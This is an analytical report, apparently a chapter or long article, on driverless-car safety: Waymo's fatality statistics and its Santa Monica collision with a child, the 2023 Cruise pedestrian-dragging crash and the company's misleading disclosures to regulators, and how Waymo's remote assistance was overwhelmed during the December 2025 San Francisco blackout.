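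Each fatal crash increases the distance a fleet needs to drive. The next table extends the RAND calculation to records with one, two or three fatal crashes and adds a second human rate that is a better match for Waymo's driving. Teoh and colleagues counted 4,895 human-driven vehicles in fatal crashes over 222 billion miles on non-freeway roads in Waymo's cities, or about 2.2 per 100 million miles. That rate is higher than RAND's partly because it counts every vehicle in a fatal crash, as the list above does for Waymos.

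| Fatal crashes so far | Miles needed at the RAND rate | Miles needed at the city rate |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 275 million | 136 million |
| 1 | 435 million | 215 million |
| 2 | 578 million | 286 million |
| 3 | 711 million | 352 million |

By the end of June 2026, Waymo had had two fatal crashes in 271 million driverless miles. At the city rate, human drivers would have had about six over the same distance. A fleet as dangerous as those drivers would have two or fewer about 6 per cent of the time, so the difference is just short of statistical significance at the usual 5 per cent level. The 95 per cent confidence interval for Waymo's rate runs from 96 per cent below the human rate to 21 per cent above it.

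The city rate may also make Waymo look safer than it is. Nearly half of Waymo's crashes in the IIHS study happened on roads with speed limits of 25 mph or less, compared with 8 per cent of the human drivers' crashes. Waymo probably spends more of its time on slow streets, where a crash is less likely to kill.

The Dallas crash raised the distance needed to 352 million miles. At roughly 4.5 million miles a week, the fleet would have reached that around early November if there had been no further deaths. On 16 November, *Crash involving Waymo cars in Phoenix injures 3* (Wong, 2026) reported that a crash involving two Waymos had left one person with life-threatening injuries. Phoenix police were investigating. The evidence suggests that Waymo's cars kill less often than human drivers, but it does not yet settle the question, because a single death can still change the statistical result.

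Waymo also cites simulations in which it reconstructed fatal crashes between human drivers in Chandler, Arizona, and replaced one of the drivers with its software. The software avoided every crash when it replaced the driver who had started it, and 82 per cent when it replaced the other driver. But because human mistakes had caused these crashes, the simulations could not include any new kind of crash that a driverless car might cause itself.

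### The child in Santa Monica

At about 8.30 am on 23 January 2026, a Waymo struck a nine-year-old girl near her elementary school in Santa Monica. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, gives a preliminary account in its *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Collision with Student Pedestrian* (2026). The car had just dropped off a passenger outside the school and turned left into 24th Street, where five vehicles were queuing in the opposite lane. The girl got out of the last one and crossed quickly between it and the large SUV ahead. The Waymo braked from 17 mph and hit her with the right side of its front end. She fell, then walked to the kerb with minor injuries. A remote assistance worker in Michigan called 911.

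Waymo said in *A commitment to transparency and road safety* (2026) that the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge from behind the SUV and slowed to under 6 mph before contact. According to its model, a fully attentive human driver would have hit her at about 14 mph. Impact energy rises with the square of speed, so that collision would have had more than five times the energy.

The model assumes an unimpaired driver who is always watching the danger, and it is based on Waymo's (2022) research on response times. This is a higher standard than the average driver in the crash statistics, who may be drunk or looking at a phone. But the model covers the driver's response only from the moment the danger comes into view.

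Philip Koopman, an emeritus professor at Carnegie Mellon University who has worked on self-driving safety for about 30 years, thinks that is the wrong place to begin. In *Is a Robotaxi Crash Really "Unavoidable"?*, he argues that a careful and competent driver would have slowed down before seeing the child, because children often run out from between cars when parents are dropping them off. He also suggested that such a driver might have taken another route, according to Axios' *Robot vs. human* (2026). Missy Cummings, a former safety adviser to NHTSA, told Axios that Waymo should release the video, including what the child was doing before she emerged.

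A rough calculation supports Koopman's point about speed. With steady braking, the square of a car's speed falls by the same amount over a given distance, whatever its starting speed. The Waymo slowed from 17 mph to about 6, so the square of its speed fell by 17² − 6² = 253. A car that started braking at the same point from any speed below about 16 mph (the square root of 253) would have stopped before reaching her. The collision happened in a 25 mph zone, but only 40 feet past the end of a 15 mph one. If the Waymo had still been going 15 mph when she appeared at the same distance, it would probably not have touched her. A human driver reacts more slowly and would have needed to approach at an even lower speed to stop in time.

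Waymo may therefore be right that its car reacted faster than a person would have, and Koopman may also be right that a good driver would have avoided the collision. Many human drivers would have passed the queue at 17 mph or faster. The collision is one of seven with pedestrians in the injury statistics, compared with the 93 that average human drivers would have had.

NHTSA opened an investigation five days later. Its *Waymo AV striking a child in the area of a school* (2026) notes that other children, a crossing guard and several double-parked vehicles were nearby. The agency is examining whether the car drove with appropriate caution given those surroundings, and how the system is meant to behave around schools at drop-off and pick-up times.

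## The Cruise pedestrian dragging of October 2023

At 9:29 pm on 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco knocked a woman into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi hit her, stopped, and then drove on with her underneath it. It belonged to Cruise, Waymo's main American rival at the time, which General Motors (GM) had bought in 2016. Cruise had run a driverless service in the city since September 2021, and its cars had driven more than five million miles without injuring a pedestrian. GM abandoned its robotaxi business fourteen months after the crash.

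Few crashes of this kind have such a detailed public record. Cruise (2024) published two investigations it had paid for. The law firm Quinn Emanuel reviewed what the company knew and what it told regulators, and the engineering consultancy Exponent worked out why the car behaved as it did. Quinn Emanuel did not interview any regulators, and Cruise redacted much of Exponent's report. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, combined the two accounts into a single timeline and drew safety lessons, which both firms had left out of their scope.

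### The crash second by second

The Cruise car, with nobody aboard, was waiting at a red light in the right-hand lane, with a Nissan Sentra beside it on the left. When the light turned green, both cars set off across Market Street. The woman then stepped into the crosswalk on the far side, against a "Do Not Walk" signal. She crossed the Cruise car's lane but stopped in the Nissan's because oncoming traffic blocked her way. The times in the table are measured from the moment the Cruise car hit her.

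| Seconds | Event | Speed of the Cruise car |
|---|---|---|
| −7.9 | The woman enters the crosswalk | 5.5 mph |
| −5.3 | She leaves the Cruise car's lane | 13.5 mph |
| −4.7 | She stops in the Nissan's lane | about 15 mph |
| −2.9 | The Nissan hits her at 21.7 mph without braking | 17.6 mph |
| −0.78 | She lands in the Cruise car's lane, 21.5 feet ahead of it | 18.4 mph |
| −0.25 | The system sends commands to brake and steer right | 19.1 mph |
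| 0 | The Cruise car hits her | 18.6 mph |
| 0.23 | Its left front wheel runs over her | – |
| 1.78 | The car stops | 0 mph |
| 1.83 | It starts to move again | – |
| 3.8 | A front wheel spins as her body resists the car's motion | – |
| 5.8 | The system registers a malfunction and begins to stop the car | – |
| 8.8 | The car stops for good, about 20 feet further on | 0 mph |

### Before the impact

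The car accelerated the whole time the woman was in its lane, and its speed more than doubled. Its prediction model, a neural network, had correctly forecast that she would be gone by the time it arrived. Koopman objects that speeding up towards a person based on such a forecast leaves less time to deal with surprises. Accelerating may also have broken California law, which requires drivers to slow down or take other necessary action when someone is in a crosswalk.

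The published speeds allow a rough estimate of how much this mattered. If the car had kept to the 13.5 mph it was doing when she left its lane, it would have been about 20 feet further back when she landed in front of it, and would have taken about two seconds to reach her instead of 0.8. Even with the same delay before braking, it could have stopped well short of her.

The system also had the information it needed to detect a dangerous situation in the next lane but did not use it. About 4.8 seconds before the impact, the paths it predicted for the Nissan and the woman were consistent with a collision between them. According to Exponent, the system checked whether either path would conflict with the Cruise car's own, but not whether the two might hit each other.

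The Cruise system's next failure was to lose track of the woman, less than a second after the Nissan hit her. From then on, it recognised her as a pedestrian only intermittently. The Nissan carried her on its hood and then its roof for about 1.7 seconds while it swerved left and then right. When the Cruise car finally braked, it was responding to an unidentified object in the road ahead. Cruise had sensibly designed the system to treat such objects as possible people, but the first braking command came 0.53 seconds after she had landed, and the car slowed by only half a mile an hour before it hit her.

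Exponent calculated that the car would have missed her if it had started braking when she landed, 0.78 seconds before the impact. This calculation allows for the delay in the brakes but leaves the system no time to detect her and respond. In its statement on the investigations, Cruise said its car "unavoidably struck her", which is a fair description only of the time after she landed.

The Nissan had hit her 2.1 seconds before that deadline for braking. Exponent estimates that drivers take two to three seconds to respond to an unexpected hazard at night, so only the quickest would have braked in time. But if the system had treated the collision beside it as a reason to brake, and had responded within the half second it later needed, it would have braked about a second and a half before the deadline. Exponent's summary nevertheless suggests that the car might have hit her even if the system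 had reacted to the Nissan's collision, which is hard to reconcile with Exponent's figures.

### Why the car drove on

Exponent found no failed sensor, computer or brake, and no ordinary software fault. The car moved again because the system had the wrong location for both the woman and the edge of the lane.

After a collision, Cruise's system estimated the severity partly from the type of object and partly from which side of the car had struck it. For this estimate, the system grouped motor vehicles with other large objects and treated everything else as people outside vehicles. Its failure to recognise the woman as a pedestrian therefore made no difference to the estimate.

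The woman's position affected how the system classified the collision. The system determined which side of the car had hit something from where it had been tracking the object just before impact. She was lying so close to the front of the car that the lidar sensors used for this could detect only one raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane. The system therefore placed her beside the car and recorded a side impact, although the car had hit her head-on and run over her.

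The system would have made an emergency stop for a frontal impact, but it mistook this one for a side impact. It therefore chose a milder response, in which the car pulls over to the outermost lane to reach a minimal risk condition. The car was already in that lane, so it should not have moved. But Cruise's map mislabeled the edge of the lane, and the system calculated that the car still had to move over. If the system had been right about either the impact or the lane, the car would probably have stayed where it was.

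The car was still for a twentieth of a second, then dragged the pedestrian about 20 feet at up to 7.7 mph. Her feet and lower legs were in view of a left-side camera throughout, and the system briefly detected them but did not identify or track them.

The car stopped because the system registered a fault in the car itself. The woman's body was holding back the car, and the wheels began to turn at different speeds. According to Quinn Emanuel's report, as described in programmer Dan Luu's published notes, the system mistook this for a failed wheel speed sensor. It then brought the car to a gradual halt. Without that second misdiagnosis, the car could have continued for up to 100 feet in search of a place to stop.

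The pullover routine was meant to get a car out of traffic, where it might cause another crash. That aim is reasonable, but the routine is safe only if the system has correctly identified and located what the car hit. Koopman argues that the car should not have moved until someone had located everyone nearby, including anyone underneath. Cruise's cars had repeatedly blocked streets and obstructed emergency crews, and he suspects that the resulting public criticism influenced the design. A short wait for a human to check would have added little to the traffic problem, and would have prevented the dragging if the human had understood the situation.

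### What the remote staff saw

Cruise's remote assistance workers were contractors at a centre in Arizona. The car sent them a three-second video within seconds of the impact, and they had a video and audio connection within about five seconds. By then the car had already started moving again without waiting for their advice, so they could not have prevented the dragging, although a very quick worker might conceivably have shortened it.

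Cruise's notes from interviews about a week later contain two brief accounts of what the workers saw. One worker reported seeing the woman "flung onto hood of AV" and added, "You could see and hear the bumps." Another reported that the car "was already pulling over to the side".

Koopman gives these notes too much weight as evidence that the remote team knew about the dragging almost immediately. Quinn Emanuel learned of the two workers only after Cruise had laid off much of its staff, and could not interview either of them. The first account also conflicts with Exponent's reconstruction, in which the woman was already lying face down in the road when the Cruise car reached her. Cruise also gave conflicting accounts of when the remote staff connected. Its chief operating officer, Gil West, wrote the next morning that the car had moved before they connected, but employees later told the DMV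 that the connection was already open when the car drove forward.

Whatever the remote staff saw, they described the crash as a minor collision, and at 9:49 pm Cruise's incident team rated it as one. By then, firefighters had used heavy rescue tools to free the woman. A contractor at the scene took more than 100 photographs and videos and noticed blood and skin on the road, two to three car lengths from where the car had stopped. Cruise did not move the crash into its most serious category until 11:31 pm. Koopman found no sign that anyone working for the company had called the emergency services. A bystander had called them two minutes after the crash.

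### An "insane hypothetical"

The next day, after a meeting with the DMV, Cruise's deputy general counsel Alicia Fenrick complained to its head of global government affairs, Prashanthi Raman, that the regulator had unrealistic expectations. It seemed to her that officials wanted the car to predict another vehicle's hit-and-run and brake for it. Raman replied that the DMV tended to ask "insane hypotheticals", and Fenrick agreed, according to the messages Luu transcribed.

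The two were discussing whether the car should have predicted the Nissan's collision, not defending its decision to drive on afterwards, which is much harder to excuse. Exponent was generally sympathetic to the car's difficulties before the impact, but concluded that an alert and attentive human driver would have known that the car had hit something and "would not have continued driving without further investigating the situation".

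Fenrick and Raman had a point about the exact sequence of events. A driver hit a woman without braking, carried her on the roof, swerved twice and dropped her in front of the Cruise car in the next lane. Engineers could hardly have been expected to write a test for that. But the Cruise car did not have to predict the whole sequence to slow down for a person standing in moving traffic a short distance ahead, and slowing down would have helped in many other possible outcomes. For example, Koopman notes that she might have noticed the Nissan and run back across the Cruise car's path.

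The same is true of the restart. A rule that the car must stay still until someone knows what it has hit would protect a person under the car, however they got there. An event can be almost unique in its details and still belong to a category that any driver should be ready for, such as a person falling in front of the car or a bump that makes drivers stop and look.

This makes the crash mixed evidence on how far driverless cars can be trusted. The restart had a simple remedy, a software update that Cruise said would have kept the car stationary. That fits the delay view that companies can learn from such failures. The car's lack of response to the collision in the next lane may be a deeper problem. A former self-driving executive told Luu that most or perhaps all driverless cars had nothing like a human's understanding of a scene. The executive guessed that most people who saw the Nissan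 hit the woman would have come to a complete stop. Luu guessed that most would have slowed down, and Exponent said only that some would have reacted. If the executive was right about the technology, recording more hit-and-runs would not by itself have given the cars a human's understanding of such a scene.

Cruise's chief executive, Kyle Vogt, also reportedly called the crash an "edge case". On 3 October, engineering and safety staff asked whether the company should ground the fleet until its cars could better detect people very close to them or underneath them. Vogt and West decided against it because of the cars' overall safety record. The crash was rare, and another like it was unlikely in the next few weeks, but Vogt and West already knew how badly the car had responded. The same fault could have injured anyone who ended up on the ground in front of a Cruise car. The company kept its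 driverless cars in service for another three weeks.

### What Cruise told regulators and the public

At 3:45 am on 3 October, Matt Wood, Cruise's director of systems integrity, told colleagues in a group chat that the car had stopped and then driven another one or two car lengths. When asked whether the woman was underneath at the time, he said he believed so. More than 100 people attended a 6 am meeting where staff discussed the dragging. Later that morning, Cruise briefed the mayor's office, NHTSA and the DMV but did not tell any of them about it.

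Cruise planned to play a 45-second video of the whole crash and then answer questions. Wood played it from his home computer, over an internet connection that kept failing. At the NHTSA meeting, according to at least two participants, he paused the video after the impact to take questions and never restarted it. Someone at the meeting remarked that the last thing you would want to do was move with a pedestrian under the car, but nobody from Cruise explained that the car had done this. Participants disagree about whether Wood or a regulator made the remark first.

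Some of those present knew the omission was important. Before the NHTSA meeting, Fenrick had called the car's second movement the "biggest issue". After the DMV meeting, she told Raman that no regulator had "really clued in" that the car had moved after running the woman over. That afternoon, the video played without interruption for San Francisco's transport, police and fire officials, who noticed the movement at once and asked about it.

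The DMV maintains that the video it saw ended when the car first stopped. Most of the Cruise employees present remember playing the full version, but one agrees with the DMV, and a check of Wood's computer was inconclusive. Quinn Emanuel considered the dispute irrelevant because Cruise should have described the dragging in words whatever the video showed.

Cruise was even less open with the press. Its first statement left out the dragging because its writers did not know it had happened. Senior leaders discussed a correction at 6:45 am and decided not to make one. Press staff kept telling reporters well into the afternoon that the car "came to a complete stop immediately after impacting the struck pedestrian". The public apparently first heard of the dragging on 6 October, when Forbes reported it, citing a local politician. Bryant Walker Smith, in *On Cruise's Crash (and Quinn's Report)*,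 concludes that Cruise misled the public and at some point began doing so intentionally.

The company's intentions towards regulators are harder to judge. Quinn Emanuel reviewed more than 205,000 documents, interviewed 88 current and former staff and contractors, and did not find that anyone had intended to deceive the authorities. It noted that Cruise had sent NHTSA the full video within hours of their meeting, which would have been unlikely in a cover-up.

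Cruise's written reports to NHTSA are more damaging. The agency requires companies to describe what happened before, during and after a crash. Cruise left the dragging out of its first report, on 3 October, and wrote in its second that it had nothing to update. Quinn Emanuel attributed this to Cruise's lawyers, who had misunderstood the rules and left most of the work to a paralegal. Cruise included the dragging in its third report, in November, after GM urged it to.

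A year later, Cruise accepted a version of events much more serious than the lack of oversight that Quinn Emanuel had described in January. Prosecutors announced in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation* that the company would resolve a criminal charge of giving NHTSA a false record with intent to impede, obstruct or influence the investigation.

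### Suspension, recall and penalties

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October 2023. Cruise stopped driverless operations in its other markets a few days later, and on 2 November it recalled 950 vehicles. According to the recall notice, the cars might try to pull over after a collision when they should stay still, for instance when a pedestrian was low on the ground in front of them. Vogt resigned, other senior managers left, and in December the company cut 24 per cent of its staff. By January, GM had scaled back its plans for self-driving cars (Fortune, 2024).

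The fines were small for a company of GM's size:

| Authority | Penalty | Other terms |
|---|---|---|
| Department of Justice | $500,000 | Three-year deferred prosecution agreement with annual reports |
| NHTSA | $1.5 million | Regular reports and quarterly meetings |
| California Public Utilities Commission | $112,500 | – |

Claims Journal (2024) gives the length of Cruise's deferred prosecution agreement with the Justice Department, which lets the company avoid trial if it keeps to the terms. Courthouse News' *Driverless car company admits to lying about pedestrian crash, but escapes prosecution* describes the company's duty to report each year. Insurance Journal's *Cruise Gets More Oversight After California Robotaxi Dragging Incident* (2024) covers the conditions attached to the federal civil penalty, and EVMagz's *NHTSA Fines General Motors’ Cruise $1.5 Million for Crash Reporting Violations*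 covers the California fine. The problem with Cruise's reporting went beyond one crash. In its settlement with NHTSA, Cruise said it had reviewed all its earlier crash reports and amended four to add missing details about what the driving system had done.

In September 2024, Cruise was restarting tests in Phoenix, Houston and Dallas, according to CleanTechnica's *Cruise And Its Parent Company, General Motors, Must Pay $1.5 Million Penalty*. On 10 December, GM announced that it would stop funding Cruise's robotaxi work, citing increasing competition and the time and money needed to grow the business. It shifted its remaining effort to driver assistance and self-driving features for privately owned cars.

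### The crash or the company's conduct?

The DMV gave two grounds for its suspension. The car's behaviour raised doubts about whether Cruise's vehicles could respond safely when a pedestrian was involved in a crash, and Cruise had failed to disclose the pullover, which made it harder for the department to judge the danger. Even if Cruise had disclosed it, the DMV would have had a reason to act, and Cruise would have needed to fix the software and probably to take its cars off the road while it did so.

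Koopman nevertheless thinks the failure to disclose was arguably the main reason Cruise had to shut down its operations. Quinn Emanuel likewise called the suspension a "self-inflicted wound". The sequence of events partly supports these judgements. The DMV had the full video by 13 October, and three days later its officials were angry mainly because they believed Cruise had misled them. But both judgements are based on Cruise's records and its employees' memories, since neither Koopman nor Quinn Emanuel interviewed the DMV.

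Officials also had little goodwill toward Cruise before the crash. In August 2023, the DMV had asked it to halve its fleet after one of its cars collided with a fire truck and a passenger was hurt. City officials had complained for months about cars that obstructed emergency crews. Officials might have been more patient after the same crash with a company that had better relations with them.

Waymo's later experience suggests that regulators do not always stop a whole service after a serious incident. After the collision with a child in Santa Monica, which Waymo described publicly, NHTSA investigated while the service continued. The DMV's later ban on Waymo covered only freeways. The comparison with Cruise is limited because the girl in Santa Monica had minor injuries and the car did not drive on with her underneath it.

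Honesty matters especially in cases like this because a failure that happens once in millions of miles hardly changes a crash rate, so a regulator has to learn what it can from the single event. It depends on the company for the video, the sensor data and an explanation of what the software did. If the company leaves out the most important part, the regulator has no good way of knowing what else may be missing. The DMV could therefore reasonably treat Cruise's silence as a safety problem in itself.

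Cruise's end probably had several causes. The crash exposed a dangerous fault and would by itself have interrupted the service for a time. Because of its conduct afterward, the company lost most of its leadership and much of its credibility, and it was still rebuilding a year later while Waymo expanded. GM, which had to pay for that recovery, decided that the business was no longer worth the cost. GM might eventually have made the same decision without the crash, since its stated reasons would have applied to any robotaxi company that was spending heavily and trailing a competitor.

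Cruise had promised to install its software fix before its cars drove without a human driver again. The robotaxi business closed before the cars returned to public driverless service, so the fix never had a real test on the road.

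## The San Francisco blackout of December 2025 and the role of remote helpers

Cruise's remote workers could not have prevented the dragging of a pedestrian in 2023, because the car drove on before they could advise it. Waymo's cars also request help from remote workers in unclear situations. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco led to more requests than Waymo's staff could answer promptly, and its cars blocked streets and emergency vehicles.

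Most of what outsiders know about this work comes from an investigation by Senator Edward J. Markey of Massachusetts. In February 2026, he sent 14 questions to seven companies: Waymo, Tesla, Amazon's Zoox, Motional, May Mobility, Nuro and the truck company Aurora.

### How a car gets help

*Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026) compares Aurora's remote assistants to the dispatchers who pass information to human truck drivers. In an example from Motional's letter, a car meets unusual traffic controls at a pick-up point, stops, and sends a remote worker a description of the situation and a proposed plan. The worker can approve the plan or suggest another, such as two lane changes to get around a blockage. The car then checks its surroundings again and moves only if it detects no danger.

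Waymo's letter describes a similar process. A car sends a request when it meets an ambiguous situation in which more context might help, even if it could confidently proceed without it. Software passes the request to an available agent certified for that kind of question. The agent has not been watching the car, and returns to a shared pool after answering. Some requests are as simple as checking whether the cabin is clean. For harder ones, the agent may suggest a path around an obstacle.

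The information remote helpers get depends on the company. Zoox's staff get the car's view of the scene, its audio and its planned actions, while Motional's staff see only what the outside cameras and sensors pick up.

The car's software decides whether to follow a remote agent's advice. In one of Waymo's published examples, an agent suggested a route, but the car waited because a cyclist was about to enter it. Once the road was clear, the car backed up to make space, the agent proposed merging again, and the car merged.

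A message takes about 150 milliseconds to travel between a Waymo car and an agent in the United States, and about 250 milliseconds if the agent is abroad. The whole exchange, including the time the agent needs to look and respond, takes seconds on average. Waymo says its cars resolve the vast majority of their requests for help before an agent replies.

If a Waymo loses its connection to the remote agents, it can keep driving until it finds a suitable place to pull over. But if the connection works and the agents are slow to answer, a car that has asked for confirmation at a dark traffic signal waits until one responds, as Waymo (2026) explained in a filing with the CPUC.

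After a collision, a Waymo pulls over whether or not a human has confirmed the crash, which carries the risk that Cruise's pullover routine exposed. A senior team in the United States then deals with the police, the passenger and the tow truck. The team can also use a tool to prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder of a fast road at 2 mph. By February 2026, Waymo had used the tool only in training. Tesla goes further and lets its staff drive a stuck car remotely at up to 10 mph.

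### Seventy agents for 3,000 cars

In February 2026, Waymo had about 70 agents on duty at any time for a fleet of 3,000 cars, or about one for every 43 cars, according to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026). About half of the agents work in two cities in the Philippines and the rest in Arizona and Michigan. The agents abroad must have a local driving licence, a clean driving record and good English, and Waymo trains them in American road rules.

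The website Human Progress argued that this ratio shows the cars handle the vast majority of situations themselves. The ratio does rule out the suspicion that people are secretly driving the cars, since nobody could steer 43 at once, but it is much weaker evidence of how often the cars need help. Waymo's fleet was driving about four million miles a week, or roughly 24,000 an hour. If each answer took a minute, 70 agents working without a pause could give 4,200 answers an hour, or about one for every six miles driven. The true rate may be far lower, but the staffing figure alone can't establish that.

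Waymo says requests per mile have fallen significantly as its software has improved, and it adjusts staffing to match. If 70 agents covered the late November fleet reported by Rivers, each would have 64 cars.

### What the companies would not disclose

Senator Edward J. Markey asked seven companies how many remote sessions they had per mile or per trip, and how many of those sessions changed what the car did. All seven refused to answer, according to *Remote Back Seat Operators*, a report from Markey's office. Waymo called the figures trade secrets and said the raw number of requests was not material to its system's performance. May Mobility said its rate was changing too fast to indicate future rates, and that companies measure it differently.

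These objections have some merit. A request to check for litter counts the same as a request for a way around a crashed lorry. A car that seldom requests help may also be overconfident, like the Waymos that drove into closed freeway lanes. But the companies could have addressed both by publishing narrower figures, such as how often a car cannot continue until someone answers and how long it waits.

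The investigation did obtain figures for the delay on the line. A dash in the table means that the Senate report gives no figure.

| Company | Typical one-way delay, milliseconds | Worst case, milliseconds |
|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 | 500 |
| Waymo, agents in the US | 150 | – |
| Waymo, agents in the Philippines | 250 | – |
| Nuro | 200 | – |
| Motional | 300 from the car, 80 back to it | – |
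| Zoox | – | 333 |
| Aurora and Tesla | – | – |

Markey's office considers the longer delays dangerous, which is partly why it objects to Waymo's overseas staff. It cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving unsafe, but acknowledges that nobody has established a similar limit for remote assistance. Although an extra tenth of a second matters a great deal to someone steering, it matters very little to someone telling a stationary car that a traffic light has no power. The delays that caused trouble in San Francisco lasted minutes, mainly because cars had to wait for a free agent.

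The office's doubts about the quality of the advice are better supported. Every company said its cars would ignore dangerous suggestions, yet a Waymo illegally passed a school bus after a remote helper gave it wrong information.

### The blackout

The power cut began with a fire at a substation owned by Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), the local utility. At one point the outage affected 130,000 customers, according to Bloomberg Government's *Waymos Froze, Blocked Traffic During San Francisco Power Outage* (2025). Nearly a third of the city lost power, and officials advised residents to stay home. Between noon and 11 pm, 829 Waymos spent some time in the affected area.

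The times below come from Waymo's filing and from *Reply Comments of the San Francisco Municipal Transportation Agency* (2026), which the agency wrote with the city's police, fire and emergency departments.

| Time | Event |
|---|---|
| About noon | The first traffic signals go dark, and Waymo's cars cross them without notable trouble |
| 2:20 pm | Firefighters reach the substation, find a Waymo blocking traffic and have to move it |
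| About 3 pm | Waymo begins to bring some cars in because its own facilities have lost power |
| About 5 pm | Requests for confirmation rise well above normal, and agents take longer to answer |
| 5:28 pm | City staff call Waymo about a car in the way of an ambulance, which arrives 40 minutes late |
| 5:43 pm | Dispatchers call about a Waymo that is blocking a street near a fire, and are still on hold ten minutes later |
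| 5:55 pm | Waymo suspends its service |
| 6–8 pm | The city receives more reports of stuck cars than at any other time that day |

Waymo programs its cars to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, as human drivers should. The cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, according to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world*. But some cars sent requests for a remote agent to confirm that they could go, a check Waymo had introduced as a precaution when its service was new. As more signals failed and traffic thickened, the requests piled up, and some cars sat at intersections with their hazard lights on, in some cases blocking other Waymos.

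Waymo's fleet made 1,593 stops of at least two minutes in the affected area. Some later accounts misreported this as more than 1,500 stalled cars, nearly twice as many as were there. After over 96 per cent of the stops, the car eventually drove on by itself. Waymo points out that the total also includes stops for ordinary reasons, such as traffic jams. Even if every long stop had happened at a dark signal, the cars would have crossed more than four dark signals for each one. Most crossings therefore went well, but failures were common enough to disrupt the city.

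San Francisco identified 42 incidents involving driverless cars between 2 pm and midnight, compared with six on the previous Saturday. In seven of them, a Waymo blocked a public transport vehicle, once for 41 minutes. The city thinks its count is far too low because its staff had more urgent things to do than file reports. Waymo knew of two cars that emergency crews had moved by hand, but the city documented at least four such incidents.

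The backlog also affected Waymo's telephone line for emergency services. Dispatchers called it 31 times and spent more than two and a half hours on those calls, most of it on hold. One call lasted 53 minutes. Mayor Daniel Lurie finally phoned Waymo's chief executive and asked the company to take its cars off the road. The line had also failed during an emergency in June 2025, when dispatchers called five times but got no effective response until the mayor texted Waymo.

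Waymo's explanation is incomplete. A car was already blocking firefighters at 2:20 pm, more than two and a half hours before requests surged. Two days after the power cut, a Waymo spokesperson also blamed "its impact on local connectivity" for some of the delays, according to LightSource's *WTF happened to Waymo during the blackout*, but the January filing attributes them to the volume of requests. Smith's *On Waymo's Traffic Jams* suggests two further possibilities, that the cars rejected the advice they received or that Waymo managed its queue badly.

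Outsiders can't settle this because Waymo has not published the number of requests or the response times, as the San Francisco Taxi Workers Alliance complained in its *Reply Comments on Email Ruling Providing Questions for Prehearing Conference* (2026). Waymo at first withheld even the number of stopped cars, calling it a trade secret, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026). It released the number of stops three weeks later.

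### Why the queue grew so quickly

A well-staffed operation can fail within minutes. Suppose 3,000 cars each request help once an hour, and each answer takes an agent one minute. That makes 50 requests a minute, so if 70 agents are on duty, on average 50 are busy and 20 are free.

This margin is comfortable if the requests are independent. The number in any one minute then typically varies by about 7 in either direction (the square root of 50), and it would exceed 70 in well under 1% of minutes.

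Now suppose that a power cut makes every car ask three times as often:

requests: 3,000 × 3 = 9,000 an hour

answers: 70 × 60 = 4,200 an hour

shortfall: 9,000 − 4,200 = 4,800 an hour

After a quarter of an hour, the agents would be up to 1,200 requests behind, and a new request would wait about 17 minutes. Because a waiting car does not send another request, the backlog would level off at about 1,600 cars. The other 1,400 would then be sending 4,200 requests an hour, which is as many as the agents can handle. More than half the fleet would be stuck at any given time, each car for about 23 minutes.

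The real power cut affected only about a third of Waymo's cars. For total requests to triple, those cars would have had to ask for help about seven times as often as usual, which is plausible where a car meets a dark traffic signal every few blocks.

The problem gets worse as a fleet grows. A fleet of 300 cars that requested help at the same rate would need 5 agents on average, but about 12 on duty to cover chance variation equally well. Those 12 could cope if requests doubled. The 70 agents for the fleet of 3,000 could not, because they can handle only 1.4 times the usual load. When requests are independent, their total varies proportionally less in a larger fleet, so a bigger company can safely keep fewer spare staff per car, until a single event affects all the cars at once. Waymo says its confirmation checks had worked in smaller outages, as one would expect from this arithmetic.

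Managing the queue poorly can add to the delay. Smith notes that when robotaxis block one another, staff may have to free particular cars first, which is difficult if the system treats each car as independent. If agents answer requests in the order they arrive, they could end up advising a car that other cars are still blocking.

### Waymo's fixes and its critics

Waymo's main remedy was to reduce the number of requests its cars send to remote helpers. Waymo's product director told city supervisors that the company can now mark an area as blacked out, so a car with this information no longer needs to send a request at each dark signal (Wang, 2026, *San Francisco leaders press Waymo on stalled robotaxis during December power outage*). A sudden rise in requests about dark signals now also triggers an alert so that staff can act sooner.

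At the March 2026 hearing, Waymo apologised for the disruption and described more training for its emergency-line staff and a new system for prioritising problems. According to the San Francisco County Transportation Authority (SFCTA), the company would not disclose the ratio of remote staff to cars, how long its cars had obstructed traffic, or when it would have the capacity to respond faster. Waymo had published the figures of 70 agents and 3,000 cars two weeks earlier.

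Waymo called the power cut a "novel challenge", but Missy Cummings, a former NHTSA adviser, disagreed. "This is not an edge case," she said in Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies*. "California loses power all the time." Philip Koopman called the failure "entirely foreseeable", according to Smart Cities Dive. Tesla (2026) also disputed Waymo's description and told the CPUC that its own cars had completed every ride that day. But Tesla's cars in California had human drivers, as Electrek pointed out, so those rides did not test driverless technology.

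Cummings and Koopman make the stronger argument. A dark traffic signal is a familiar situation, and Waymo had written a rule for it that mostly worked, but an unusual number of cars encountered dark signals at the same time. Engineers will not find this kind of failure by testing a single car, however many situations they try, because it appears only when they consider the whole fleet and the people who support it.

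Koopman worries more about an earthquake. In Insurance Journal's *Waymo's San Francisco Outage Raises Doubts Over Robotaxi Readiness During Crises*, he called the blackout "just a shot across the bow". After an earthquake, cars might meet rubble, fallen wires and crowds in the road as well as dark signals, and the mobile network might be down too. Waymo's blackout marker would address only the dark signals. An earthquake also comes without warning, unlike the storm of November 2026.

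Koopman and Cummings want companies whose fleets pass a certain size to obtain further permits by showing that they can handle a large-scale failure. Cummings also wants federal rules to require backup remote staff. San Francisco asked the state for emergency plans that grow with the fleet and for joint exercises to test them. Any of these would address the weakness in the queue for remote help more directly than a fix for dark signals. Keeping enough spare agents for a rare disaster would be expensive, though, so companies will probably also need cars that can get out of the way without remote help.

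### Does remote help mean that autonomy is incomplete?

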